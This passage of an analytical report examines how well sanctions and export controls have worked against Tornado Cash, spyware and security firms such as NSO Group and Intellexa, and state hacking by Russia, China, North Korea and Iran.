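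Chainalysis found that the money going into Tornado Cash fell by 68% in the 30 days after the listing. In a 2024 staff report for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Brownworth, Durfee, Lee and Martin studied a longer period and found an immediate and lasting fall in use. They also found that some of the operators who add transactions to Ethereum refused to process Tornado Cash transactions, but enough others processed them to keep the service running.

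The listing seems to have discouraged law-abiding users most. That still hurt money launderers, because a large theft is harder to hide in a pool with few other users. North Korean hackers moved much of their laundering to another mixer, Sinbad, which the authorities seized in November 2023. Elliptic reported in March 2024 that the hackers were using Tornado Cash again, although it was still under sanctions.

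### Why a US court ruled against the listing

Six Tornado Cash users sued the Treasury, with funding from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. They lost in a Texas district court in 2023 but won on appeal in November 2024, in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*.

The case depended on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that provides the legal basis for most American sanctions. It lets the president block property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The appeals court reasoned that people can own something only if they can keep others from using it. Nobody can stop anyone from using the unchangeable pools, so the court held that they weren't property. The judges noted that anyone with an internet connection could still use the pools even under sanctions.

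The Treasury argued that the pools were at least contracts or services, which its regulations also count as property. The court held that they were not contracts, because a contract needs at least two parties and the pools had nobody on the other side. It also held that they were not services, because a service is something someone performs and the pools were tools used to perform one. The judges acknowledged that criminals' use of the pools was a real problem, but said that it was up to Congress to update the 1977 law.

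The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the sanctions list on 21 March 2025. It said the removal was at its discretion and that it was still concerned about North Korean money laundering. In April the Texas court declared the listing unlawful and barred the Treasury from enforcing it, because the Treasury could otherwise have listed Tornado Cash again.

### What the ruling means for software that nobody owns

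The ruling covers only software that nobody can change, control or keep others from using, which excludes almost all ordinary software. A program that its developer can still update or switch off may count as property. The court didn't decide whether the developers and token holders together formed an organisation that OFAC could list. The decision doesn't bind courts in other parts of the United States, in Britain or in the EU.

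But even if the Treasury had won, a listing could not have coerced the pools. A listed company can drop its criminal customers in the hope of getting off the list, but nobody could change the pools' code. OFAC could only discourage people from using the pools and businesses from helping them, as it did in 2022. It could do no more than that about an AI agent that nobody controlled, although such an agent might depend more on rented servers that a hosting company could turn off.

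OFAC could also list the people who built the software. It listed Roman Semenov, a founder of Tornado Cash, in August 2023 and left him on the list when it removed the mixer. American prosecutors charged Semenov and another founder, Roman Storm. In August 2025 a jury convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business, but couldn't agree on whether he had conspired to launder money or violate sanctions.

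Acting against developers may deter others from building similar tools, but it can't shut down pools that the developers no longer control. It also raises the question of how responsible programmers should be for what strangers do with their code. The case for holding them responsible is stronger if they keep profiting from the service after learning that criminals use it, as prosecutors said Storm had done.

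## Listing technology companies: security firms, contractors and spyware makers

A hosting company can sometimes evade sanctions by moving its internet addresses to a new firm overnight. This is harder for a software developer, which has engineers to pay, a name its customers know and often shareholders. Since 2021, Western governments have used sanctions and export controls against several such companies, mostly for supplying spies with skills or tools. One lost more than 90% of its value, while another more than tripled its revenue in two years.

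The difference may come from how much each company depends on the countries imposing the sanctions for customers, capital, staff or technology. Sanctions should have little effect on a company that can find all of these elsewhere.

### Positive Technologies

On 15 April 2021, OFAC listed Positive Technologies, a Moscow company whose software looks for security flaws and intruders. It accused the company of supporting Russian intelligence and hosting conferences where the FSB and GRU recruited hackers. The company denied wrongdoing.

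Americans could no longer do business with the company, but few had done so before. In a Reuters report the following month, the company said that about 97% of its clients were in Russia and that losing its American business would make little difference to revenue (Marrow, 2021).

The sanctions listing probably had more effect on where the company's shares could trade. Russian companies that went public usually sold shares in Moscow and abroad, most often in London or New York. The holding company, Positive Group, announced that its shares would trade only in Moscow, in roubles, with three Russian brokers helping to keep the market active. Trading began on 17 December 2021 at 770 roubles a share. The price had risen about 69% by the time existing shareholders offered more of their stock in 2022, according to Inquirer's *Russia’s Positive Technologies launches secondary share offering*. Foreign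 investors might have pushed the price higher, but the invasion of Ukraine would have driven most of them away within months.

Sales grew 51% in 2020, the year before the listing. ICT.Moscow's *Positive Technologies Increases the Volume of Sales by 28% in 2021* (2022) reports 28% growth the next year and a 46% increase in the company's base of large corporate customers. The listing could have slowed sales growth, but 28% was within the company's May target range of 20% to 40%.

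Positive Technologies' revenue then rose from 7.1 billion roubles in 2021 (ICT.Moscow, *Positive Technologies’ Revenue Increases by 28% Over the Year*, 2022) to almost 23.7 billion in 2023 (Statista, *Revenue of Positive Technologies from 2018 to 2023*). Much of that increase probably came from the war, because Western security companies left Russia in 2022 and the Russian government pushed organisations to replace foreign software. The 2021 results are therefore better evidence of the listing's effect, and they show little damage. Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Russia's Information Security Industry Expands International Footprint* also concluded that the sanctions had little effect.

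### Kaspersky

Kaspersky, Russia's best-known antivirus company, had much more to lose in the United States. In June 2024 the Commerce Department banned the sale of its software there. Antivirus programs can read almost any file on a computer and install updates automatically, and officials feared that Moscow could order the company to misuse that access. Kaspersky denied that it was a security threat and said it would keep selling some products despite the ban, according to Fortune's *Cybersecurity firm Kaspersky denies that it is a security threat* (2024). Fortune's *Cybersecurity giant Kaspersky to shutter all US operations* (2024) reported that the company decided the following month to close all its American operations.

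The Commerce Department also put three Kaspersky companies on the Entity List, and OFAC listed 12 senior executives but not the company itself or its founder, Eugene Kaspersky. Banks outside the United States therefore had less reason to stop serving the company than if OFAC had frozen its assets.

Kaspersky's business survived elsewhere. Kaspersky (2026) reported revenue of about $836 million for 2025, up 4% from 2024, with sales to businesses up 16%. In the Middle East, sales to businesses grew 23% and sales to consumers 39%, according to Security MEA's *Kaspersky Revenue Climbs to $836 Million in 2025*.

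By the company's own figures, business sales rose 16% but total sales rose only 4%, so its other sales must have grown very slowly or fallen. Losing American consumers may be one reason, since they could still buy the software in the first half of 2024. But the damage seems to have been mostly limited to the US market.

### Chinese contractors

Chinese security agencies buy some of their hacking from private companies. Western governments have listed several of these contractors since January 2025, but there is little public evidence about the effects.

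**Integrity Technology Group** is a Beijing security company whose shares trade in Shanghai. American officials accused it of running a botnet, a network of hijacked devices such as home routers and cameras, for the hacking group Flax Typhoon. The FBI took control of the botnet in September 2024. OFAC listed the company on 3 January 2025, Britain in December 2025, and the EU in March 2026.

OFAC listed **Sichuan Juxinhe** on 17 January 2025 for direct involvement in the Salt Typhoon espionage campaign. In August 2025 the United States and a dozen allies issued a technical warning that named the company as a supplier to Chinese military and civilian intelligence. The EU has not put it on its cyber sanctions list.

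**i-Soon**, which the EU lists as Anxun, sold hacking services to Chinese police and intelligence offices. In February 2024 someone published many of its internal documents, including contracts and staff chats. American prosecutors charged eight of its employees in March 2025 and said the company's price was between $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. Britain listed the company in December 2025, three months before the EU.

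If these companies sell mainly to the Chinese state, they can probably replace a Western bank or supplier without much trouble. Nobody outside the companies seems to know whether they lost customers, staff or money. Lausberg, writing when the EU listed the Chinese companies, found minimal data on the assets frozen under earlier EU cyber listings. Any later decline at i-Soon would also be hard to attribute to sanctions, because the leak had exposed its clients and prices two years before the EU acted.

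### NSO Group

NSO Group is the Israeli maker of Pegasus, spyware that can take over a phone and read its messages. It sells to governments, some of which have used Pegasus against journalists and political opponents. On 4 November 2021 the Commerce Department put NSO Group on the Entity List. Arab News reported that the same announcement covered Candiru (also Israeli), COSEINC (Singapore) and Positive Technologies.

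NSO was in financial trouble before it was listed. It had stopped serving at least seven customers since 2019, giving up contracts worth $80 million to $100 million a year, according to The Star's *NSO Group burned up most of its cash* (2021). By June 2021 it had only $29 million in free cash and owed $500 million, Globes reported when Moody's downgraded the company that November. Its revenue was already falling in the third quarter, according to documents described by BNN Bloomberg (2021).

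Being placed on the Entity List made it harder for NSO to recover. The company had been courting American investment funds, hoping that American ownership would improve its reputation. In December the American bank Jefferies said it intended to give up its administrative role on NSO's debt, although the list did not prohibit that work. The Record reports that NSO defaulted on the $500 million, that its creditors foreclosed on its parent company in 2023, and that the blacklisting is also thought to have reduced its revenue. NSO laid off staff. John Scott-Railton of Citizen Lab, a Toronto research group that investigates spyware, told CyberScoop that NSO's strategy seemed to be "hold on and hope for an acquisition miracle".

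NSO still had enough money to keep developing Pegasus. It lost $9 million in 2023 and $12 million in 2024, according to court testimony reported by Calcalist, an Israeli business newspaper. But *Eight things we learned from WhatsApp vs. NSO Group spyware lawsuit* reports that its research unit, which looks for flaws in phones and apps, spent $52 million in 2023 and $59 million in 2024. If the export control had deprived NSO of technology, the company would presumably have had less to spend this money on.

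In October 2025 a group led by the Hollywood producer Robert Simonds agreed to buy NSO for tens of millions of dollars, according to Calcalist's *NSO to be acquired by U.S. investors*. Investors had valued it at $1 billion about six years earlier. The new owners have campaigned to get it off the Entity List so that it can sell in the United States. *Critics pan spyware maker NSO’s transparency claims* describes a company report that promised to respect human rights but omitted the number of customers NSO had rejected or suspended, which earlier reports had included. NSO wants to enter the American market, which gives the US government some influence over it, but the published evidence of reform so far is mostly promises.

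Customers are still using Pegasus. The Citizen Lab's *Targeting Democracy* (2026) found with high confidence that someone had used it that year to hack the phone of Vladan Đokić, the rector of the University of Belgrade and a supporter of Serbia's student protests. According to Starks's *Pegasus, NoviSpy variant spyware found on devices of Serbian activists* (2026), this was the first Pegasus infection of 2026 that the group had confirmed forensically.

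NSO has also faced a lawsuit from the messaging service WhatsApp over a 2019 operation against more than 1,400 WhatsApp users. *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million* (Kovacs, 2025) reports that the judge cut the jury's punitive damages from $167 million to $4 million but ordered NSO to stop targeting WhatsApp. According to CyberScoop, NSO had argued that such an order would "force NSO Group out of business".

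The order took effect in January 2026. In June WhatsApp's owner, Meta, asked the court to hold NSO in contempt, alleging that NSO had since created at least 23 accounts and used WhatsApp to send malicious links. The Wire reports that Meta identified more than 20 chat groups used to test or demonstrate the spyware. If Meta is right, neither the Entity List nor the court order stopped NSO's spyware work.

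In September a California court dismissed a lawsuit against NSO Group by journalists from El Faro, a Central American news organisation. The journalists plan to appeal, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Court Dismisses Journalists’ Case Against Spyware Manufacturer NSO Group*. On 3 December, as Polish prosecutors charged nine people over surveillance, Prime Minister Donald Tusk alleged that NSO had been able to see data that Pegasus collected. NSO has long denied having such access, according to Starks (2026) in *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping*.

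Even if NSO had closed, its customers could have gone elsewhere. Its chief executive, Yaron Shohat, testified that he believed competitors had developed similar capabilities, according to Courthouse News. Skilled staff can also move to other companies. *After Pegasus Was Blacklisted, Its CEO Swore Off Spyware* (Gee, 2024) found that NSO's former chief executive, Shalev Hulio, went on to start or join several cybersecurity ventures with old colleagues.

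### Intellexa

Intellexa sells Predator, spyware that can read a phone's messages and switch on its camera and microphone. According to the Atlantic Council's *Markets matter* (2024), the business is a complex network of holding companies and suppliers, which makes it difficult to list them all at once.

The United States first used export controls against Intellexa, putting several of its companies on the Entity List in July 2023. OFAC added an asset freeze in March 2024, listing founder Tal Dilian, one other person and five companies. ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists, reported that OFAC listed five more people that September, along with the Aliada Group, a British Virgin Islands company that had allegedly enabled tens of millions of dollars in transactions.

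More than a year later, Intellexa was still operating. A letter from five U.S. senators (2026) cites Google researchers, who wrote in December 2025 that the company had "adapted, evaded restrictions, and continues selling digital weapons". Amnesty International and several news organisations reported the next day that customers were still using Predator to spy on activists and journalists.

On 30 December OFAC removed three of the seven people from its list. The Record's *Treasury removes sanctions for three executives tied to spyware maker Intellexa* names them as Merom Harpaz, Andrea Gambazzi and Sara Hamou. OFAC had called Harpaz a top executive, said Gambazzi's company held the rights to distribute Predator, and described Hamou as a specialist in setting up offshore companies. The Treasury told Reuters (Satter) that all three had asked it to reconsider and had "demonstrated measures to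 separate themselves" from Intellexa.

If the Treasury is right, sanctions may have persuaded three people to leave the business, a modest success for coercion. But the Treasury did not explain what the measures were, and the senators complained that it had ignored an earlier request for a briefing. Even if the three managers left, Predator could stay on sale, so their departure would not show that the sanctions had constrained the group.

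Greek law may yet have more effect on the people involved. In February 2026 a court convicted Dilian and three other executives of offences including illegal access to computer systems. They face up to eight years in prison, according to *Spied on by governments with Israeli spyware* (Rijtano, 2026). Eight victims later sued Intellexa and people they believe are linked to it for €1 million each, according to *Greek wiretapping victims sue spyware firm Intellexa for damages* (The Straits Times, 2026).

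### Export controls and asset freezes compared

An asset freeze is formally stricter than an Entity List designation, because Americans can still pay, lend to or own a company that is only on the Entity List. SpyLedger (2026), a database of spyware companies, notes that NSO was on the Entity List but not under an asset freeze. This allowed American investors to take over NSO while it was still on the list, as heise online's *US investors take over spyware manufacturer NSO Group* describes. Under an asset freeze, they would have needed OFAC's permission.

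A freeze also covers more of a corporate group, because of OFAC's 50 percent rule. Washington delayed the Commerce Department's equivalent rule for the Entity List as part of its trade truce with China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps that rule suspended until at least 10 January 2027. A listed company's affiliate may therefore still be able to buy American technology, provided it doesn't pass the technology on.

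The companies under stricter measures did not fare worse. Positive Technologies faced an asset freeze and then the Entity List, and kept growing. Intellexa also faced both and kept selling. NSO faced only the Entity List and defaulted on its debt. Lenders and investors can treat an export control as a warning about a company, even when the law lets them keep dealing with it, and this especially hurts a company with heavy debts.

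Both measures also depend on politics. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration was holding off on adding more than 100 Chinese companies to the Entity List to avoid friction with Beijing. Similarly, the administration had reportedly shelved sanctions on China's intelligence ministry.

### Does dependence explain the results?

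| Company | What it needed from the sanctioning countries | What happened | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive Technologies | Very few customers; possibly investors | Floated in Moscow and kept growing | Good |
| Kaspersky | American customers, among many others | Lost the US market but grew elsewhere | Good |
| NSO Group | Lenders and investors | Defaulted and changed owners; Pegasus still in use | Partial |
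| Intellexa | Probably dollar payments and banking | Kept selling Predator | Poor |
| Chinese contractors | Probably little | No clear effect known | Untested |

Although the same restriction hit NSO and Positive Technologies on the same day, the gap between their later fortunes exaggerates how much dependence mattered. NSO already had $500 million in debt and falling revenue, and might have defaulted anyway. Positive Technologies later benefited from a war that drove out its competitors.

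NSO relied heavily on outside capital, which may help explain why its value collapsed. But its customers were governments, and some of them kept using Pegasus despite US disapproval. This suggests that a listing can ruin a company's owners and lenders without doing much to protect the people its customers spy on.

Intellexa is the hardest case for the explanation because it moved large sums in dollars, so an American asset freeze should have hurt it. One possible reason it did not is that Intellexa's main bases were in Europe, and the EU has not put it on its cyber list. Another is that Intellexa's companies were hard to trace to their owners, and a bank can only refuse a customer it recognises. Dependence may matter only when the sanctioning government can find the companies that buy and borrow.

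The explanation would also be circular if researchers judged a company's dependence only by the damage it suffered. Positive Technologies is better evidence because it disclosed its share of Russian clients within weeks of the listing, before anyone knew how its sales would turn out. For the Chinese contractors, researchers would need similar figures on customers and suppliers, along with accounts from before and after each listing.

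Companies can also become less dependent on Western business. Kaspersky is growing quickly in the Middle East, and *Eurasia Daily Monitor* describes Russian security companies expanding in countries that want less Western technology. As they win customers there, another round of Western sanctions would cut off a smaller share of their business.

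## Judging whether sanctions changed what states do

Sales figures or court testimony showed outsiders roughly how NSO and Positive Technologies fared under sanctions and export controls. Intelligence agencies publish no comparable information, so outsiders can judge whether sanctions changed a state's hacking only from the attacks that victims discover and what officials choose to reveal.

The available evidence suggests that sanctions have made hacking harder for some states but have rarely persuaded any of them to stop. The best example of a state backing down is China in 2015, when the United States had threatened sanctions but not imposed them.

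### What would count as success

Whether sanctions worked depends on their purpose. Sanctions coerce a state if they are at least part of the reason it cuts back the attacks they targeted. They constrain a state if they make its hackers spend more, wait longer or give up some operations. They succeed as a signal if the intended audience notices and acts differently, for instance if another government makes the same accusation.

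Governments are often vague about which of these they want. The EU's general guidelines say that sanctions should change the target's policy or activity, while its cyber regulation aims "to deter and respond to cyber-attacks". British guidance refers to preventing attacks. The American orders state no aim beyond dealing with a threat, according to the *Israel Law Review* article *Fighting Cyber Attacks with Sanctions*.

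Even when the aim of sanctions is clear, researchers can't observe what a sanctioned state, such as Russia, would have done without them. Other countries are a poor comparison because governments mostly sanction the states that attack them most. Comparing the same state before and after a listing is also unreliable, because governments tend to act after an unusually bad attack, and the following year might have been calmer anyway.

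Sanctions also tend to come with other measures. In December 2016 the United States sanctioned Russia's two main hacking agencies, expelled 35 Russian officials and closed two Russian compounds in response to election interference. If Russian hacking had then fallen, nobody could have said which measure caused the drop. The same difficulty affects research on UN sanctions. United Nations University's *UN Targeted Sanctions* (2017) found that diplomacy accompanied UN sanctions in 97% of cases, other countries' sanctions in 90%, and the threat or use of force in 62%.

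*Rethinking Cyber Deterrence in a Multipolar World* (Hurel and Mott, 2025) concluded that it is still unclear whether deterrence measures, including sanctions, have reduced the number or severity of attacks on critical infrastructure. Hurel and Mott point out that no cyberattack has caused a nationwide catastrophe. Deterrence measures may have helped prevent one, but so may the fear of military retaliation or the difficulty of carrying out such an attack.

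### Why counts of attacks mislead

The obvious measure is the number of attacks. A tracker run by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, recorded about 88 suspected state operations in 2020, most of them espionage. The tracker can include only operations that someone discovered, traced to a state and made public.

Suppose a state's hackers break into 100 networks in one year and the victims discover 40 of the intrusions. The next year, after a sanctions listing, the hackers break into only 80 networks, but victims have better monitoring and discover 48 of the intrusions. The public count rises from 40 to 48 even though the hackers broke into a fifth fewer networks.

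A fall in the number of known attacks can also make sanctions look more effective than they were. Hackers who see their methods described in an indictment may learn to hide better, so fewer attacks are detected while the spying continues. Companies may fix the flaws that made earlier attacks easy. A government may also give its hackers different work. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, for example, a fall in Russian attacks on another country might have meant only that the hackers were busy with the war.

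A simple count also gives a stolen mailbox the same weight as NotPetya. Better evidence would come from the hackers' operations, such as how much a money launderer charges after a sanctions listing or how long a unit takes to replace its servers. Intelligence agencies may know some of this, but they rarely publish it.

### Success rates for UN sanctions

Researchers have much better data on UN Security Council sanctions. Thomas Biersteker, Sue Eckert and Marcos Tourinho developed a database with the Targeted Sanctions Consortium, a group of more than 50 scholars and officials. According to the Graduate Institute's *Targeted Sanctions*, the database covers all targeted UN sanctions from 1991 to 2014. The researchers divided the 23 country sanctions regimes into 63 episodes. A new episode usually begins when the Security Council changes the type, target or purpose of the sanctions.

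For each purpose, the researchers scored an episode's outcome from 1 to 5 and the UN sanctions' contribution to that outcome from 0 to 5. A contribution of 0 means the sanctions made things worse, 3 means they reinforced other measures, and 5 means they were the most important factor. Under the codebook (Targeted Sanctions Consortium, 2019), sanctions are effective only if the outcome scores at least 4 and the contribution at least 3. If the outcome scores 3 and the contribution is high enough, the result is "mixed".

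Biersteker and van Bergeijk, in *How and When Do Sanctions Work?*, give the success rates.

| Purpose | Minimum outcome to count as effective | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Coerce | The target meets most of the Security Council's objectives or comes close to their core purpose | 10% |
| Constrain | The target's costs rise and it makes at least minor changes of strategy | 27% |
| Signal | The sanctions state the norm and strongly stigmatise the target | 27% |

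*UN Targeted Sanctions Datasets* reports an overall success rate of 22%. With only 63 episodes, a 10% success rate for coercion means about six successes at most, so reclassifying two or three cases would change that rate considerably. The contribution score also depends on the researchers' judgement about what would have happened without sanctions.

These rates probably overstate how well cyber sanctions coerce states. UN sanctions bind every member state and can include arms or commodity embargoes, whereas a cyber listing usually affects a few people who may own nothing abroad. In a separate database of nearly 200 cases, about a third of sanctions succeeded. Biersteker and van Bergeijk found that the rate rose to almost half when trade between the two sides exceeded 10% of the target's economy, but listing a few military hackers stops almost no trade.

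The rates may still understate the value of threats. Biersteker and van Bergeijk argue that threatening sanctions works better than imposing them, because a target willing to give in can do so before sanctions start. A database of imposed sanctions therefore contains mostly stubborn targets and leaves out some successes.

### The *Israel Law Review* study

In *Fighting Cyber Attacks with Sanctions*, Vera Rusinova and Ekaterina Martynova of HSE University in Moscow found at least 20 episodes of cyber sanctions between January 2015, when the United States responded to the Sony hack, and August 2022, when it sanctioned Tornado Cash. By their count, the United States, the EU and Britain had sanctioned more than 200 people and organisations for hacking.

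They included an episode only if a government imposed sanctions over an alleged attack by another state. This excluded threats, cases that led only to diplomatic protests or criminal charges, and sanctions on criminals with no government links. Excluding threats matters most, because it leaves out the threat of sanctions against China in 2015.

Rusinova and Martynova found no "visible changes in the number and intensity" of cyberattacks. They thought sanctions had little power to coerce or constrain states, mainly because the people listed were unlikely to have money in the West or to need Western funding. But they judged sanctions effective as signals and as a way to stigmatise attackers.

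This was an overall judgement, not a statistical result. According to the paper, there was too little data to calculate success rates like those for UN sanctions. A Russian state university employs its authors and funded the research, and Russia is the main target of the sanctions they studied. That is a reason to check their reasoning, but most of it relies on public Western documents, and Western researchers have also found little sign of coercion.

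Their finding about signals is less secure. They show that governments issued strong statements with their sanctions, but on the UN researchers' scale a strong statement counts as effective only if the target also suffers serious stigma. If a listing states the norm clearly but only somewhat stigmatises a Russian officer, the UN researchers would call it mixed at best.

The article also uses a helpful test from the political scientist Francesco Giumelli, which is whether another response would have achieved more with similar drawbacks. For example, on the day of the November 2018 midterm elections, American military hackers cut off internet access at the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that spread propaganda online. This constrained the company more directly than a sanctions listing could, but it carried a greater risk of retaliation and didn't last.

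### China: a threat that seemed to work

In August 2015 American newspapers reported that the White House was preparing sanctions on Chinese companies that had profited from stolen trade secrets. President Xi was due to visit the following month, and he first sent a senior security official, Meng Jianzhu, to Washington to negotiate. On 25 September Obama and Xi announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" hacking to steal trade secrets for its own companies.

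The promise didn't cover ordinary espionage, such as stealing government personnel records. American officials believed China had just stolen the records of more than 21 million people.

*Red Line Drawn* (2016), by the security company FireEye, is the best-known count of what happened next. FireEye examined 72 groups that it suspected of working in China or for the Chinese state. It found that they had broken into networks 262 times since early 2013, including 182 times in the United States. Intrusions fell by about 90% in the two years to mid-2016.

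The decline began in mid-2014, shortly after American prosecutors charged five Chinese military hackers in May. That was almost a year before Obama signed the April 2015 sanctions order and more than a year before the agreement. The threat of sanctions therefore can't explain why the decline began, though it might explain why it continued in the summer of 2015.

FireEye suggested several other causes. Xi was reorganising the military and tightening control over it, which probably reduced hacking by soldiers for private profit. Security companies had exposed many Chinese operations, and the hacking groups may have switched to fewer, better-chosen targets. The groups may also have become harder to detect, and FireEye could count only the intrusions it found. Another security company, CrowdStrike, reported new Chinese attempts to hack American technology and drug companies within weeks of the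 agreement.

The hacking did not stay low. Cloud Hopper was under way in 2016, and in November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said that China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed. By then the two countries were in a trade war, so China had less to gain from keeping its promise. The later Salt Typhoon campaign is weaker evidence that China broke the agreement, because the agreement never covered spying on phone companies for intelligence.

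The threat of sanctions probably still helped bring about the promise itself. China made it within weeks of the newspaper reports, which fits the view of several RUSI participants that the threat had some influence. The threat was also better targeted than most cyber listings, because it was directed at companies that sold goods abroad and could lose customers, whereas the hackers had little to lose. The demand was also narrow, and Biersteker and van Bergeijk say narrow demands are easier for a target to meet.

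### Russia: years of listings and continued attacks

Russia has faced more cyber listings than any other country. The table pairs some of the main sanctions with a later attack that Western governments blamed on Russia.

| Sanctions | Later attack |
|---|---|
| December 2016: the US lists the GRU and the FSB | June 2017: NotPetya |
| March 2018: the US lists the GRU again, partly over NotPetya | April 2018: the attempted hack of the OPCW |
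| April 2021: the US responds to the SolarWinds espionage campaign with new listings and limits on lending to the Russian state | February 2022: an attack on the satellite company Viasat as Russia invades Ukraine |
| January 2025: the EU lists three GRU officers over the attacks on Estonia | December 2025: the attack on Poland's energy grid |

The sanctions clearly didn't make Russia stop its cyberattacks. They could still have prevented some, but there is no public evidence that they did.

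The attack on Poland is especially hard to reconcile with the idea that sanctions deter attacks. On 29 December 2025 hackers tried to destroy equipment and data at wind and solar farms and at a plant that supplied heat to almost half a million customers. In July 2026 the EU and Britain blamed the 16th Centre of the FSB, a Russian agency that had been under American cyber sanctions for nine years.

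The investigation also showed how hard it is to judge the effect of sanctions on a particular unit. In January 2026 the security company ESET linked the malware, with medium confidence, to Sandworm, the GRU group behind NotPetya. Poland's computer emergency team linked the attackers' infrastructure to a group associated with the FSB. A researcher who relied on ESET would have counted the attack as a repeat offence by a unit on the EU's cyber list. The later accusation by the EU and Britain points to a unit that was not on that list.

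The United States also sanctioned people close to the Kremlin, hoping they might press President Putin to change course. In April 2018 it listed several Russian billionaires, partly because it said they profited from a system responsible for cyberattacks and other hostile acts. Oleg Deripaska, who controlled the aluminium company Rusal, said in a lawsuit that the sanctions had cost him more than $7.5 billion, about 81% of his wealth, although *Forbes* put the loss at $3.1 billion.

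*Fighting Cyber Attacks with Sanctions* found no significant fall in Russian hacking after the sanctions. One possible reason is that the billionaires hurt by the sanctions had little influence over the intelligence services. Financial losses can coerce a government only if the people who suffer them can change its decisions.

Russia did act against some criminals. In January 2022 the FSB arrested 14 alleged members of the ransomware group REvil, two months after new American sanctions and seven months after President Biden had asked Putin for help. The sanctions may have contributed, but so may the wider negotiations over Ukraine, which Russia invaded the next month. Giving up a few criminals would also have been much easier for the Kremlin than restraining its own officers.

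Isolating the effect of cyber sanctions on Russia has become almost impossible since the invasion. Western governments and their allies sanctioned 8,330 Russian individuals and 1,543 organisations between February and October 2022 alone. Adding a few hackers to that total would probably make little difference to the Kremlin's calculations.

### North Korea: more theft, but harder to spend

North Korea steals cryptocurrency to raise money for its government, so researchers can measure its hacking in dollars. Chainalysis has published these estimates.

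| Year | Estimated theft by North Korean hackers |
|---|---|
| 2021 | About $400 million |
| 2022 | $1.7 billion |
| 2023 | $660 million |
| 2024 | $1.34 billion |
| 2025 | $2.02 billion |

Sanctions evidently haven't coerced North Korea into stopping, but the yearly theft totals are a poor guide to whether sanctions have constrained it. The February 2025 theft from the exchange Bybit accounted for about $1.5 billion of that year's total. Without it, the 2025 total would have been lower than 2024's.

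The estimates can also change long after the event. Chainalysis first put the 2023 total at just over $1 billion, then reduced it by about a third when it decided that North Korea probably hadn't carried out some of the large thefts. The original figure made that year's fall look much smaller. The fall came after the Tornado Cash listing of August 2022, but many other things affect how much hackers steal, including the price of cryptocurrency and the security of exchanges.

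Theft totals also don't show how much money the government can spend. Participants in RUSI's meeting saw the most effect on cashing out. Former officials said the better American operations had depended on studying what the hackers needed and how they made decisions.

RUSI gives no figure for how much of the stolen money North Korea loses or how much launderers charge it, so the size of the effect is unclear. The Bybit case suggests the effect has limits. A month after the theft, the exchange's chief executive said investigators could still trace almost 89% of the money but that less than 4% had been frozen.

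North Korea also earns money by placing IT workers in foreign companies under false identities. On 28 October 2026 OFAC listed 10 people and one organisation involved in this work, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses*. They included two Russians, Ilya Boykov and Vitold Obertas, each accused of laundering about $3.5 million in cryptocurrency. The others were North Korean workers and managers and a company that handled money for some of them.

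*US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings* (Greig, 2026) describes links between the new targets and two companies that the United States had already sanctioned. Both Russians allegedly laundered money for Amnokgang, sanctioned in March. Boykov also allegedly helped Alis, sanctioned in 2024, and one of the new North Korean targets was a senior Alis employee. If the Treasury is right, Alis was still operating two years after it was sanctioned.

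That could mean the earlier listing failed, or that it constrained the company by forcing it to rely on launderers who took a share or could be caught. Telling these apart would require knowing how Alis moved its money before 2024 and what that cost.

The amounts tied to particular people in the October listings add up to about $8.4 million, assuming none was counted twice. That is about 0.4% of what North Korean hackers stole in 2025, so the October listings alone could not have cost the North Korean government much. The Treasury has listed dozens of people and companies over the IT worker scheme this year, and the combined effect of those listings may be larger.

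### Iran: constraints that are hard to separate from everything else

Participants in RUSI's meeting thought sanctions had constrained Iranian hackers more directly than Russian ones, particularly by limiting their access to Western technology and international financial services. This is plausible, but the United States already had very broad sanctions on Iran, so a hacker in Tehran would struggle to buy American software or use an international bank even without being on a cyber sanctions list.

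One older American operation probably constrained Iranian hackers for a while. In September 2020 OFAC sanctioned the hacking group APT39, a front company and 45 people associated with it. The FBI published the group's malware at the same time so that companies could detect it. Publishing the malware would have forced the hackers to replace their tools even without the sanctions.

On 24 August 2026 the Treasury sanctioned four Iranians over hacking for Iran's intelligence ministry and a fifth for receiving or using stolen business information. It accused three of the four of stealing data from American energy companies, defence contractors, hospitals and banks since at least late 2023. The fourth was allegedly one of the hacking group's leaders.

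Starks (2026), in *Treasury sanctions alleged Iranian hackers as part of ‘economic D-Day’*, reports that the Treasury named another leader, Behzad Mesri, whom it had first listed in 2018. Eight years under sanctions evidently hadn't driven him out of hacking. The Treasury also said that some members put their own profits ahead of the ministry's work and had attacked Iranian companies. Sanctions might have more influence on members who hack for money than on committed intelligence officers. But sanctions might also make hacking more attractive by closing off better jobs abroad.

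The effect of the August listings will be hard to measure because the United States has been at war with Iran since February. The war may itself reduce Iranian hacking or provoke more of it in retaliation, so a change in either direction may not be due to the listings. The Treasury announced the listings as part of a much larger package that it called an "economic D-Day", intended to cut every economic lifeline of the Iranian government. Sabatini and Isard (2025), writing for the London think tank Chatham House, warn that exaggerated language and competing goals create unrealistic expectations of sanctions.

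### What officials and experts concluded

RUSI gives the most favourable assessment of cyber sanctions against states. It concluded that they are mainly useful for making attackers change tactics, accept delays and take greater risks, and did not expect them to stop the attacks quickly. British officials at the September 2025 meeting said that sanctions by one country alone were unlikely to have much effect.

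RUSI's participants also ranked targets by how vulnerable they are to sanctions. They thought an asset freeze or travel ban was unlikely to deter an intelligence officer. In their view, contractors, cryptocurrency exchanges and suppliers had more to lose, and criminal groups were even more vulnerable.

These are the views of officials, researchers and security experts who spoke anonymously. RUSI also used official documents and other research, but it didn't measure attacks or costs before and after listings. Some participants had helped design or carry out sanctions, which gave them a reason to judge the sanctions favourably. They may also have seen secret evidence, but readers can't tell which of their claims rest on it.

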